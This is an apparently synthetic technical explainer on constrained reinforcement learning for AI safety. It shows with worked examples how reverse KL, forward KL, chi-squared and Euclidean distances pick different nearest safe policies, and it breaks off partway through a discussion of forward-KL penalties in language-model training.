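# How the choice of distance decides which safe policy training produces

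## Why "the closest safe model" has more than one answer

Developers who want a safer AI system usually start from a model that already works and try to change it only as much as the safety requirement makes necessary. There are several common ways to measure that change, and which of two altered models is closer to the original can depend on the measure. Training can therefore produce different models even when the starting model and the safety requirement are the same.

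A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. A robot controller is a policy whose actions are motor commands. A language model is also a policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action. The reference model is the fixed model from which developers measure change, usually the model as it stood before the current training stage.

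### A safety requirement leaves a choice

Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number to the reward, a cost that the policy incurs for unwanted behaviour. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the expected cost of a policy π as

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where s and a are the states and actions along the way and the discount factor γ, below 1, makes later costs count for less. The safe set is then every policy whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

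$$\Pi_C=\{\pi : J_C(\pi)\le d\}.$$

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a prompt with a helpful answer, a refusal or a harmful answer. The harmful answer has a cost of 1, the others have a cost of 0, and the cost limit d is 0.05. The safe set then includes a model that always refuses, one that always helps, and one that helps 50% of the time, refuses 45% of the time and does harm 5% of the time. If the reference model helps 60% of the time, refuses 20% of the time and does harm 20% of the time, training has to take at least 15 percentage points away from the harmful answer. The cost limit doesn't determine whether those points go to the helpful answer, the refusal or both.

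If the reward were right, we could choose the safe policy that maximises it. In practice, the reward is nearly always a proxy that tracks what the designer wants over familiar behaviour and may fail elsewhere. This is the main reason for staying near a reference model.

### Three places where a distance enters training

D(π, π′) denotes the developer's chosen measure of the difference between policies π and π′. Such measures are usually called distances, although most of the candidates are not distances in the mathematical sense, because D(π, π′) can differ from D(π′, π).

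The first place is a **penalty**. Training maximises the reward r minus a multiple of the distance to the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large strength β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets the policy move further away to gain reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses, usually uses this form. The formula contains no safe set, so nothing in it keeps the policy's cost under a limit unless the reward already accounts for that cost.

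A **projection** does contain one. It replaces a policy π₀ by the nearest member of the safe set:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi_C} D(\pi,\pi_0).$$

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits every policy update into two steps. The first improves reward and ignores cost. The second moves the result to the closest policy that satisfies a linear approximation of the cost limit.

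A **trust region** limits how far one update may go from the last policy, π_k:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

where J is the expected total reward. Achiam and colleagues add the cost limit to the same problem, so that each new policy has to be both nearby and safe. The centre of a trust region moves with training, whereas the reference model in a penalty stays put. A thousand updates, each within δ of the one before, can end a long way from the start.

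A distance between policies must also combine the changes at many states into one number. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) calls for a limit on the change at every state. That makes far too many constraints to solve, so the method limits the average change over the states that the old policy visits. The average can stay within the limit even if the policy changes a lot in a rarely visited state.

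The relative importance of the three has been shifting. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert describes the penalty as part of most RLHF implementations as of 2026. But in *Lecture 10*, which accompanies the chapter, Lambert reports that recipes for tool-using agents are dropping it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes have no reference model. These recipes instead limit drift from the policy that generated the training samples, which is closer to a trust region.

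### The distances and what each one punishes

**Euclidean distance** compares the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network:

$$\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref},i})^2}.$$

Euclidean distance between parameters penalises movement in every parameter equally, whether or not the behaviour changes. Developers often adopt it without deciding to. Achiam and colleagues point out that maximising a linear approximation of the reward within a Euclidean trust region yields the ordinary policy gradient.

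The **Fisher matrix** converts a small parameter change into the change it causes in the output probabilities. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the standard definition, which for a policy reads

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)^\top\big],$$

with the average taken over situations and over the policy's own actions. The squared size of a small step v is vᵀFv, so this measure punishes a parameter change only as far as it alters behaviour. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F gives the natural gradient, the steepest direction per unit of behavioural change. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) adds that the resulting distance does not depend on how the designer happened to parametrise the policy, and that the Fisher metric is essentially the only one with this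 property. Euclidean distance lacks it: rescale one parameter, adjust the network so that it behaves exactly as before, and the distances change. In the projection step of Yang and colleagues the whole difference between the two comes down to one matrix. They minimise ½(θ−θ′)ᵀL(θ−θ′), with θ′ the parameters before projection, and L is either the identity matrix or F.

The remaining measures compare probabilities directly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, averages the logarithm of a probability ratio, and it matters whose average one takes. **Reverse KL** uses the trained policy's:

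$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\Big].$$

It punishes the trained policy for giving probability to responses that the reference model rarely produced. **Forward KL** uses the reference model's average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\Big].$$

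Forward KL penalizes the trained policy for taking probability away from responses that the reference model produced. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the two penalties this way. The penalties average over different models' responses, which affects how easily each can be estimated. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that an unbiased gradient estimate of forward KL needs samples from the reference model, while reverse KL is easy to estimate from the trained model's own samples. Online reinforcement learning already produces samples from the trained model, which partly explains why reverse KL became the default.

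**Chi-squared divergence** is the reference model's average of the squared relative change in probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1\Big)^2\Big].$$

It gives the heaviest penalty to a large relative increase in the probability of a response that was unlikely under the reference model. Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½ in their definition but omit it from their training objective, so anyone copying a value of β should check which form it belongs to.

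Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared are all **f-divergences**. Each is the average, under the reference model, of a convex function f(u) of the probability ratio u = π(a)/π_ref(a). The function is u log u for reverse KL, −log u for forward KL, and (u−1)² for chi-squared.

All of these look at actions. An **occupancy measure** records where the actions lead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a:

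$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

A KL or chi-squared divergence between two occupancy measures, for example χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref), penalizes a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy seldom reached. Laidlaw and colleagues show why comparing occupancy measures is needed with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy doses insulin and the proxy reward penalizes the cost of the insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin stays close to the reference policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once and stops, no later state depends on the response, so comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures give the same result. The results can differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

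Occupancy measures also show how large the safe set is. Expected cost is a weighted sum over μ, so in a task with finitely many states the limit d is a single linear inequality, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) writes the whole constrained problem as a linear program. The inequality rules out some behaviours and normally leaves a continuum of others.

### Small changes hide the difference between the KLs

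For a small enough change the two KLs are nearly equal. Write the ratio as u = 1 + ε, where ε is the relative change in a response's probability. For small ε,

$$u\log u\approx\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2,\qquad -\log u\approx-\varepsilon+\tfrac12\varepsilon^2.$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the reference model's average of ε is exactly zero and the first terms vanish. What remains in both cases is half the average of ε², which is half the chi-squared divergence. A small parameter step v changes the log-probability of a response by about vᵀ∇log π. The average of ε² is therefore vᵀFv, and

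$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta+v}\|\pi_\theta)\approx\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\theta+v})\approx\tfrac12\,v^\top F v.$$

Martens gives the same second-order term for both directions, with an error of third order in v.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the agreement disappears. Suppose a policy has only two responses, one harmful and one harmless, and training changes the probability of the harmful one.

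| Harmful response: reference → trained | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 | 0.00063 |
| 0.20 → 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 → 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 40 |
| 0.000001 → 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 | 1.0 |

When training nearly eliminates a common harmful response, forward KL is four times as large as reverse KL. When a rare one becomes common, reverse KL is the larger of the two, and chi-squared is far larger than both. In the last row, the probability moves by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the three distances differ widely because the response has become a thousand times as likely. So "small" has to mean a small relative change in the probability of every response that matters, not just a small total shift in probability.

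For trust regions with a tight δ, the direction of the KL therefore matters little. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first in their constraint and Achiam and colleagues put the new one first, but a second-order approximation turns both into the same Fisher quadratic form. *CPGD* (2025), a method for training language models, also puts the old policy first when measuring each update, partly for computational convenience and because the two gradients differ little while the probability ratios stay near 1. The direction may matter more for a penalty towards a fixed reference model, since training may move the policy far enough from that model for the higher-order terms to dominate.

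### Two meanings of "forward" and "reverse"

Authors use "forward KL" and "reverse KL" in two ways. In the first, which the definitions above follow, the terms describe the penalty towards the reference model. In the second, they describe the loss used to fit a target distribution. Forward KL then puts the target first, KL(target‖π), and reverse KL puts the trained policy first, KL(π‖target). *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) defines the terms in the second way.

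The link between the two is the policy that maximises reward minus a reverse-KL penalty. It is the reference model with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states an exact identity, here with β for the penalty strength:

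$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Because β log Z is constant, maximising the left side minimises KL(π‖π*). Ordinary KL-penalised training is therefore "reverse" in both senses, which is probably why the confusion persists.

*Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) includes an algorithm that is forward in the second sense and reverse in the first. The reference model is the behaviour policy, which collected the data. The method uses it to build one target π* of the kind just shown, then fits a network to that target with either KL(π*‖π) or KL(π‖π*). The version that uses KL(π*‖π) is called "forward KL", but its target is the optimum under a reverse-KL penalty towards the behaviour policy.

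Changing the fitting loss doesn't change the target, and a network flexible enough to represent π* has the same optimum under either loss. The two losses favour different solutions mainly when, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) puts it, the model family "is not expressive enough". Changing the penalty does change the target, so findings about the loss are not evidence about the penalty, or the reverse. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a separate optimal policy for each direction of the penalty.

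Lambert uses both senses within one chapter, calling the usual RLHF penalty a reverse KL to the reference model and calling supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses) a forward KL to the data. The second label doesn't describe a penalty, because plain supervised fine-tuning has none. The safest way to read a method is to write out both arguments of the KL and check whether the fixed one is the reference model or a target built from it. From here on, "forward" and "reverse" describe the penalty towards the reference model unless a target is named.

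## Working out the nearest safe policy under each distance

Suppose a chatbot can give three responses to a prompt: a harmless one with cost 0, a mildly harmful one with cost 1 and a severely harmful one with cost 10. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so its expected cost is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.75. The developer wants an expected cost of at most 0.25.

The nearest safe policy lies exactly at the limit, since a policy with a lower expected cost has moved further than it needed to. Call its probability of severe harm s. The limit and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 then fix the other two:

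$$(0.75+9s,\;\;0.25-10s,\;\;s),\qquad 0\le s\le 0.025.$$

The distance decides the value of s.

### The general formula

The derivation rests on two assumptions. The policy can take any probabilities at all, and the reference model gives every response some probability, a condition known as full support. Let p(a) be the reference probability of response a, q(a) its new probability and c(a) its cost. An f-divergence asks for the q that minimises Σ p(a) f(q(a)/p(a)). The method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term for the cost limit, with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and another for the requirement that q sums to 1, with a multiplier ν:

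$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_a p(a)\,f\!\Big(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\Big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_a q(a)c(a)-d\Big)+\nu\Big(\sum_a q(a)-1\Big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(a) is zero, as long as q(a) is positive:

$$f'\!\Big(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\Big)=-\nu-\lambda\,c(a).$$

Solving for the ratio q(a)/p(a) gives the projection. *Minimization of divergences on sets of signed measures* (Broniatowski and Keziou, 2010) gives the same formula for any number of linear constraints. The right-hand side depends on a response only through its cost, so the projection multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal costs by the same factor. The choice of f determines how that factor falls as the cost rises.

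**Reverse KL.** Here f(u) = u log u and f′(u) = log u + 1, so the factor is an exponential of the cost:

$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{-\lambda c(a)}}{\sum_b p(b)\,e^{-\lambda c(b)}}.$$

In the example, λ = 0.272 lowers the expected cost to 0.25 and gives the policy (0.783, 0.213, 0.0037). Maximizing the reward −c with a reverse-KL penalty of strength β = 1/λ gives the same policy.

**Forward KL.** With f(u) = −log u, the derivative is −1/u and the condition becomes q(a) = p(a)/(ν + λc(a)). To find ν, multiply both sides by the denominator and sum over all responses. The result is ν + λd = 1, so

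$$q(a)=\frac{p(a)}{1+\lambda\,(c(a)-d)}.$$

In the example, λ = 0.577 and the nearest safe policy is (0.818, 0.175, 0.0075). Multipliers can't be compared across distances because each distance has its own scale.

**Chi-squared.** Now f′(u) = 2(u − 1), which makes the factor a straight line in the cost. After absorbing the 2 into λ,

$$q(a)=p(a)\,\big[1-\lambda\,(c(a)-\bar c)\big],$$

where c̄ is the reference model's mean cost, 0.75. This policy lowers the expected cost by λ times the variance of the cost under the reference model. That variance is 4.6875, so a reduction of 0.5 takes λ = 0.107, and the policy is (0.756, 0.243, 0.0007). If the line falls below zero for some response, its probability becomes zero, and the constants have to be solved again for the others. Severe harm reaches that point when the limit drops to about 0.243, only slightly below the one in the example.

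**Euclidean distance on probabilities** isn't an f-divergence, but the same steps work. The derivative of Σ(q(a) − p(a))² is 2(q(a) − p(a)), so the projection subtracts an amount that depends only on the cost, however likely the response was:

$$q(a)=\max\big(0,\;p(a)-\lambda c(a)-\nu\big).$$

Without the maximum, severe harm would have a probability of −0.002. Setting it to zero and solving again gives (0.750, 0.250, 0).

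### Five policies that meet the same limit

The table adds a fifth distance, Euclidean distance on the logits, which are the raw scores a network computes for the responses. The softmax function exponentiates and rescales them into probabilities. The projection under this distance has no closed formula, so its row comes from a numerical search over s. The last two columns show the true expected cost if the developer misjudged one of the costs.

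| Distance | Harmless | Mild harm | Severe harm | Cost if severe harm is really 100 | Cost if mild harm is really 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Euclidean on probabilities | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | 0.756 | 0.243 | 0.0007 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Reverse KL | 0.783 | 0.213 | 0.0037 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Forward KL | 0.818 | 0.175 | 0.0075 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
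| Euclidean on logits | 0.885 | 0.100 | 0.015 | 1.60 | 0.45 |

All five policies have an expected harm of 0.25 on the developer's figures, but the chance of severe harm ranges from zero to 1.5%. Someone who suspects that the figure of 10 understates severe harm should prefer the policies near the top. If mild harm is the one underestimated, the policies near the bottom are better because they reduce it much more. A developer who is confident in both figures has no safety reason to prefer any of the five.

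The order of the three f-divergences doesn't depend on these particular numbers. As a function of cost, the factor q/p is a straight line for chi-squared (flat once it reaches zero), an exponential curve for reverse KL and a reciprocal curve for forward KL. Any two of the projections have the same total probability and the same expected cost, so their curves must cross at least twice over the costs that occur, and their shapes allow no more than two crossings. The more strongly curved function is higher at both ends. So whenever there are three or more cost levels and the limit binds, forward KL gives both the highest-cost and the lowest-cost response more probability than reverse KL does, and reverse KL gives them more than chi-squared does. Each pair's order reverses between its two crossings, as the mild-harm column shows.

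Whether a response can disappear altogether depends on the slope of f at zero. For both KLs the slope is infinite, so the distance added per unit of probability removed grows without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. Chi-squared has a finite slope there, so a high enough cost removes the response entirely. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial by Imre Csiszar and Paul Shields, proves that the reverse-KL projection onto a closed, convex safe set gives positive probability to every response that some policy in the set uses. An average limit combined with a KL therefore won't rule out a response, and a developer who needs it never to occur has to write that into the safe set.

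### Reverse KL as a geometry

The general theory of the reverse-KL case comes from Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, which calls the nearest distribution the I-projection. Csiszar proves the exponential form for any finite number of constraints on averages, and also a counterpart to Pythagoras' theorem. If q* is the projection of p, then every policy q that meets the constraints exactly satisfies

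$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|\,p).$$

In the example, the projection has a reverse KL of 0.0443 from the reference model, compared with 0.0504 for the forward-KL policy and 0.0517 for the policy from Euclidean distance on probabilities. Each policy's excess over 0.0443 is exactly its reverse KL from the projection. Reverse KL from the reference model is not enough to tell policies apart, since the last two have nearly the same value even though severe harm has a probability of 0.75% under one and never occurs under the other.

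*Generation with distributional control*, a method from Khalifa and colleagues (2021), trains a language model towards such a projection. The developer sets target averages for features of the text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes only about science and mentions a female person in half of its texts. The method defines the distribution that meets these averages at the smallest reverse KL from the original model, then fine-tunes a language model to approximate it. How close the result comes to the true projection depends on the fine-tuning.

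No one can list every response of a language model, but finding λ only takes samples from the reference model and their costs. For forward KL, Shekhar and Agrawal (2026), in *Dual Representation of Minimum Divergence Under Integral Constraints*, prove a formula for outcomes between 0 and 1, a range that any bounded cost fits after rescaling. In the notation used here it reads

$$\min_{q}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\max_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\log\big(1+\lambda\,(c-d)\big)\big],$$

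where the maximum runs over values of λ that keep the term inside the logarithm from going negative. The right-hand side is a concave function of one number, so a standard solver finds its peak easily. In the example the peak is at λ = 0.577, and its height, 0.075, is the forward KL between the reference model and its projection. The function to maximise for reverse KL is −λd − log E_p[exp(−λc)], which peaks at λ = 0.272. Both averages come from the reference model, so a sample that happens to contain no severe responses will give a misleading λ.

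### When the reference model never gives a response

Full support matters because the distances differ in how they handle responses that the reference model never gives. If the reference model gives only the two harmful responses, every policy within the limit must sometimes give the harmless one, which has reference probability zero. Reverse KL and chi-squared are infinite for all such policies, so neither determines a nearest one. Forward KL stays finite because it averages only over responses that the reference model gives.

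Under forward KL, there can be more than one nearest safe policy. If the reference model never gives either of two harmless responses, forward KL is the same however the policy divides a given amount of probability between them. *Information Theory and Statistics* therefore guarantees a unique forward-KL projection only when the reference model and the safe set cover the same responses.

A softmax gives every response a positive probability, so a language model that samples from its full distribution formally has full support. In practice, reverse KL makes a safe response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ almost as unreachable as one with a probability of zero, unless the cost limit leaves no alternative.

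### What changes with the coordinates

The two Euclidean rows of the table use the same definition of distance and the same reference model. They differ only in whether they describe the policy with probabilities or logits, yet they are at opposite ends of the table.

The reason is leverage. A small increase in the logit of response a changes the expected cost at the rate

$$q(a)\,\big(c(a)-\mathbb{E}_q[c]\big).$$

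A rare response has a small q(a), so lowering its logit barely reduces the expected cost, even if the response's own cost is high. Raising the logit of the common harmless response reduces it more. The nearest policy in logits therefore raises the harmless logit by 0.86 and lowers the mild-harm logit by 0.29 and the severe-harm logit by 0.57. When distance is measured on probabilities, the effect of changing a response's probability depends only on its cost, so severe harm is removed first. Euclidean distance on a network's weights would give a different policy again, which would depend on how the weights produce the logits.

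The Fisher metric avoids this. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) gives the squared length of a small change v in the probabilities as Σ v(a)²/p(a). With v = q − p, this is exactly χ²(q‖p). So the Fisher projection is the same as the chi-squared projection when we work with probabilities and fix the metric at the reference model. In logits, the Fisher length matches chi-squared only for small changes.

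That limitation matters because training methods often fix the Fisher matrix at the current policy and replace the cost with a linear approximation, as the projection step of Yang and colleagues does. If we apply this method to the example in one step from the reference model, with probabilities as the coordinates, we get the chi-squared policy. Its expected cost is exactly 0.25 because cost is linear in probabilities. With logits as the coordinates, the same method subtracts 0.107 times the cost from each logit and gives the policy (0.743, 0.239, 0.018), whose expected cost is 0.42, far above the limit.

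Taking many small steps and recomputing the Fisher matrix at each one removes the discrepancy. As the step size approaches zero, the steps follow a Fisher–Rao gradient flow. Müller and colleagues show that, for a linear objective, the flow's policy at time t maximises the objective minus 1/t times the reverse KL to the starting policy. When the objective is −c, that policy is p(a)exp(−tc(a)), rescaled to sum to 1. Its expected cost reaches 0.25 at t = 0.272, where the policy is the reverse-KL projection.

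This matters to anyone who tightens a safety limit in stages and resets the reference model after each one. According to *Information Theory and Statistics*, reverse KL is the only f-divergence for which the intermediate limits never affect the final policy. Tightening the limit from 0.75 to 0.50 and then to 0.25 changes the outcomes as follows.

| Distance | Severe harm, one stage | Severe harm, two stages |
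|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.07% | 0.16% |
| Reverse KL | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Forward KL | 0.75% | 0.60% |

When training is split into stages and the reference model is updated between them, the results under both of the other distances move towards the reverse-KL result. They converge on it as the stages become smaller and more numerous, because every smooth f-divergence with positive curvature at u = 1 is proportional to chi-squared for small changes. A developer who chooses chi-squared to suppress severe harm therefore loses some of that suppression by updating the reference model during training.

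### With a yes/no cost, the f-divergences agree

Many safety requirements have only two cost levels. A classifier labels each response safe or unsafe, and the limit d caps the probability of an unsafe one. In this case every f-divergence selects the same policy.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Let B be either class of responses, safe or unsafe, and let p(B) and q(B) be its total probabilities under the two policies. Within B, the weights p(a)/p(B) add up to 1, so

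$$\sum_{a\in B}p(a)\,f\!\Big(\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\Big)\;\ge\;p(B)\,f\!\Big(\sum_{a\in B}\frac{p(a)}{p(B)}\cdot\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}\Big)=p(B)\,f\!\Big(\frac{q(B)}{p(B)}\Big).$$

If f is strictly convex, the two sides are equal only when q(a)/p(a) is the same for every response a in B. The smallest distance for a given change in a class's total probability therefore comes from multiplying the probability of each response in the class by the same factor.

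It remains to choose the total for the unsafe class. Call its reference probability u, with u > d, and its new probability v. After the rescaling, the divergence is u f(v/u) + (1−u) f((1−v)/(1−u)). This is a convex function of v with its minimum at v = u, so among the permitted values the best is v = d. The projection is

$$q(a)=\frac{d}{u}\,p(a)\ \text{ if } a \text{ is unsafe},\qquad q(a)=\frac{1-d}{1-u}\,p(a)\ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe}.$$

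The solution does not depend on the function f. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, prove this for any number of classes whose probabilities are fixed in advance. They were studying how people should revise their beliefs after learning new probabilities for a set of events, and the rescaling is a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed for that purpose. They also show that different distances can give different answers when the constraints no longer fix the probabilities of a single set of non-overlapping classes, and they urge caution about claims that one distance gives the only correct revision.

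Suppose a reference model gives three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), only the first response is unsafe, and the limit on unsafe probability is 0.10. The two safe responses must then gain 0.40 in total. Minimizing any strictly convex f-divergence multiplies both of their probabilities by 1.8, which gives (0.10, 0.81, 0.09). Minimizing Euclidean distance on probabilities adds 0.20 to each, which gives (0.10, 0.65, 0.25). If the second response is a normal answer and the third is gibberish that the classifier labels safe, this makes the gibberish five times as likely as before. Minimizing Euclidean distance on logits gives (0.10, 0.867, 0.033), which makes the gibberish less likely than before.

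Strict convexity is necessary for the nearest safe policy to be unique. Total variation, which sums the absolute changes in probability, is an f-divergence with f(u) = |u − 1|, which has straight segments and so isn't strictly convex. The policies (0.10, 0.81, 0.09) and (0.10, 0.65, 0.25) are equally far from the original policy under total variation, so minimizing it doesn't determine which of them training produces.

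A limit of zero leads to the familiar method of sampling from the reference model, discarding unsafe responses and sampling again. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the resulting distribution as the reverse-KL projection of the reference model and notes that it keeps the relative probabilities of all permitted responses. The nearest safe policy under chi-squared is the same distribution. Forward KL is infinite for any policy that assigns zero probability to a response the reference model can give, so at a limit of exactly zero it is infinite for every safe policy and can't identify a nearest one.

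### Many prompts and limited networks

The agreement holds for one prompt, or for many prompts that each have their own limit. A limit on the average over prompts brings the disagreement back, because the distances divide the improvement differently. Consider two equally frequent prompts for which the reference model responds unsafely 50% and 10% of the time, and suppose the average unsafe rate must fall from 30% to 15%. Minimising the average divergence over the two prompts gives these rates:

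| Distance | Unsafe rate, first prompt | Unsafe rate, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 27.9% | 2.1% |
| Reverse KL | 26.2% | 3.8% |
| Forward KL | 25.5% | 4.5% |

Within each prompt, all three still keep the relative probabilities of the safe responses. Jensen's argument doesn't apply to the average because a policy can't change how often each prompt appears. If a projection could change this, it would rescale whole prompt–response pairs and make the more dangerous prompt rarer.

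The other assumption, that the policy can take any values, fails to some degree in every real network. The same weights produce the responses to all prompts, so lowering the probability of one unsafe response may also change the relative probabilities of the safe ones. If no setting of the weights reproduces the rescaled policy, each distance selects the nearest policy the network can represent. These policies may no longer be the same, even with a yes/no cost on a single prompt.

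## Choosing the direction of the KL penalty

Nearly all developers who penalise a language model for moving away from its reference model use reverse KL. Since 2025, several research groups have disagreed about whether forward KL would preserve more of the reference model's abilities, and whether the direction matters much.

### The best policy under each penalty

As before, p(a) is the reference probability of response a and q(a) is its probability after training. With reverse KL, the best policy is the exponential reweighting given earlier:

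$$q(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With forward KL, training maximises Σ q(a)r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over policies whose probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q(a), which is r(a) + βp(a)/q(a), is the same constant for every response. If we call that constant Λ, the best policy is

$$q(a)=\frac{\beta\,p(a)}{\Lambda-r(a)}.$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove that exactly one Λ above the highest reward makes these probabilities add up to 1, provided the reference model sometimes gives a response with that highest reward. Multiplying the condition by q(a) and summing over all responses gives Λ = β + r̄, where r̄ is the trained policy's average reward. So

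$$\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\bar r-r(a)}.$$

With a forward-KL penalty, a response that earns exactly the average reward keeps its reference probability, and one that earns less loses some probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best forward-KL policy never cuts a response's probability by more than a factor of 11, while the best reverse-KL policy can cut it by a factor of about 22,000 (e¹⁰).

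Korbak and colleagues read the reverse-KL formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the factor e^{r/β} as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal, because without it a policy may maximize expected reward by repeating a single response forever. The reading also separates choosing a target distribution from fitting a network to it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) builds on this argument for rewards of 0 and 1. As β approaches zero, the posterior becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

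The forward-KL formula doesn't fit the Bayesian reading, because the relative weight of two responses depends on Λ, and therefore on the rewards of all the other responses. Under Bayes' rule, the relative weight of two hypotheses depends only on their own priors and likelihoods.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. Both labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. Suppose the target has two peaks and the fitted distribution q must be a single bell curve. Minimising the reverse KL, KL(q‖target), puts q on one peak, because it heavily penalises probability in the gap between the peaks. Minimising the forward KL, KL(target‖q), stretches q over both peaks, because it heavily penalises missing either one.

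GX-Chen and colleagues ran this fit, then repeated it with a distribution that has a separate adjustable probability for every outcome. This distribution reproduced both peaks under either direction of the KL, consistent with the earlier point that the fitting loss matters mainly when the model can't match the target. The main dispute is whether the labels also describe a penalty towards a reference model in a network as flexible as a language model.

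### The case for forward KL

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often raises a model's single-attempt score but lowers its multi-attempt score, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this drop to the choice of penalty. They argue that reverse KL narrows the model to a few ways of answering, while training with no penalty does nothing to preserve old skills. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it keeps training the model to produce them.

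Their method, DPH-RL, first has the original model attempt each training question eight times. A question counts as mastered if at least six attempts succeed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or seven for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model then answers each mastered question once more, and the question stays in the mastered set only if that answer is correct. On the unmastered questions, training maximises reward with no penalty. On the mastered ones, it minimises only a divergence from the reference model, computed from the stored answers. One version uses forward KL, and another uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KLs from each policy to an equal mixture of the two.

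In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama on BIRD, a benchmark of questions that the model answers by writing database queries. They then tested it on BIRD, on Spider (which has different databases), and on six mathematics benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts per question. The baselines were GRPO, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, and DAPO, a variant that allows larger updates. Neither had a KL penalty here. The α-divergence in the table runs from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

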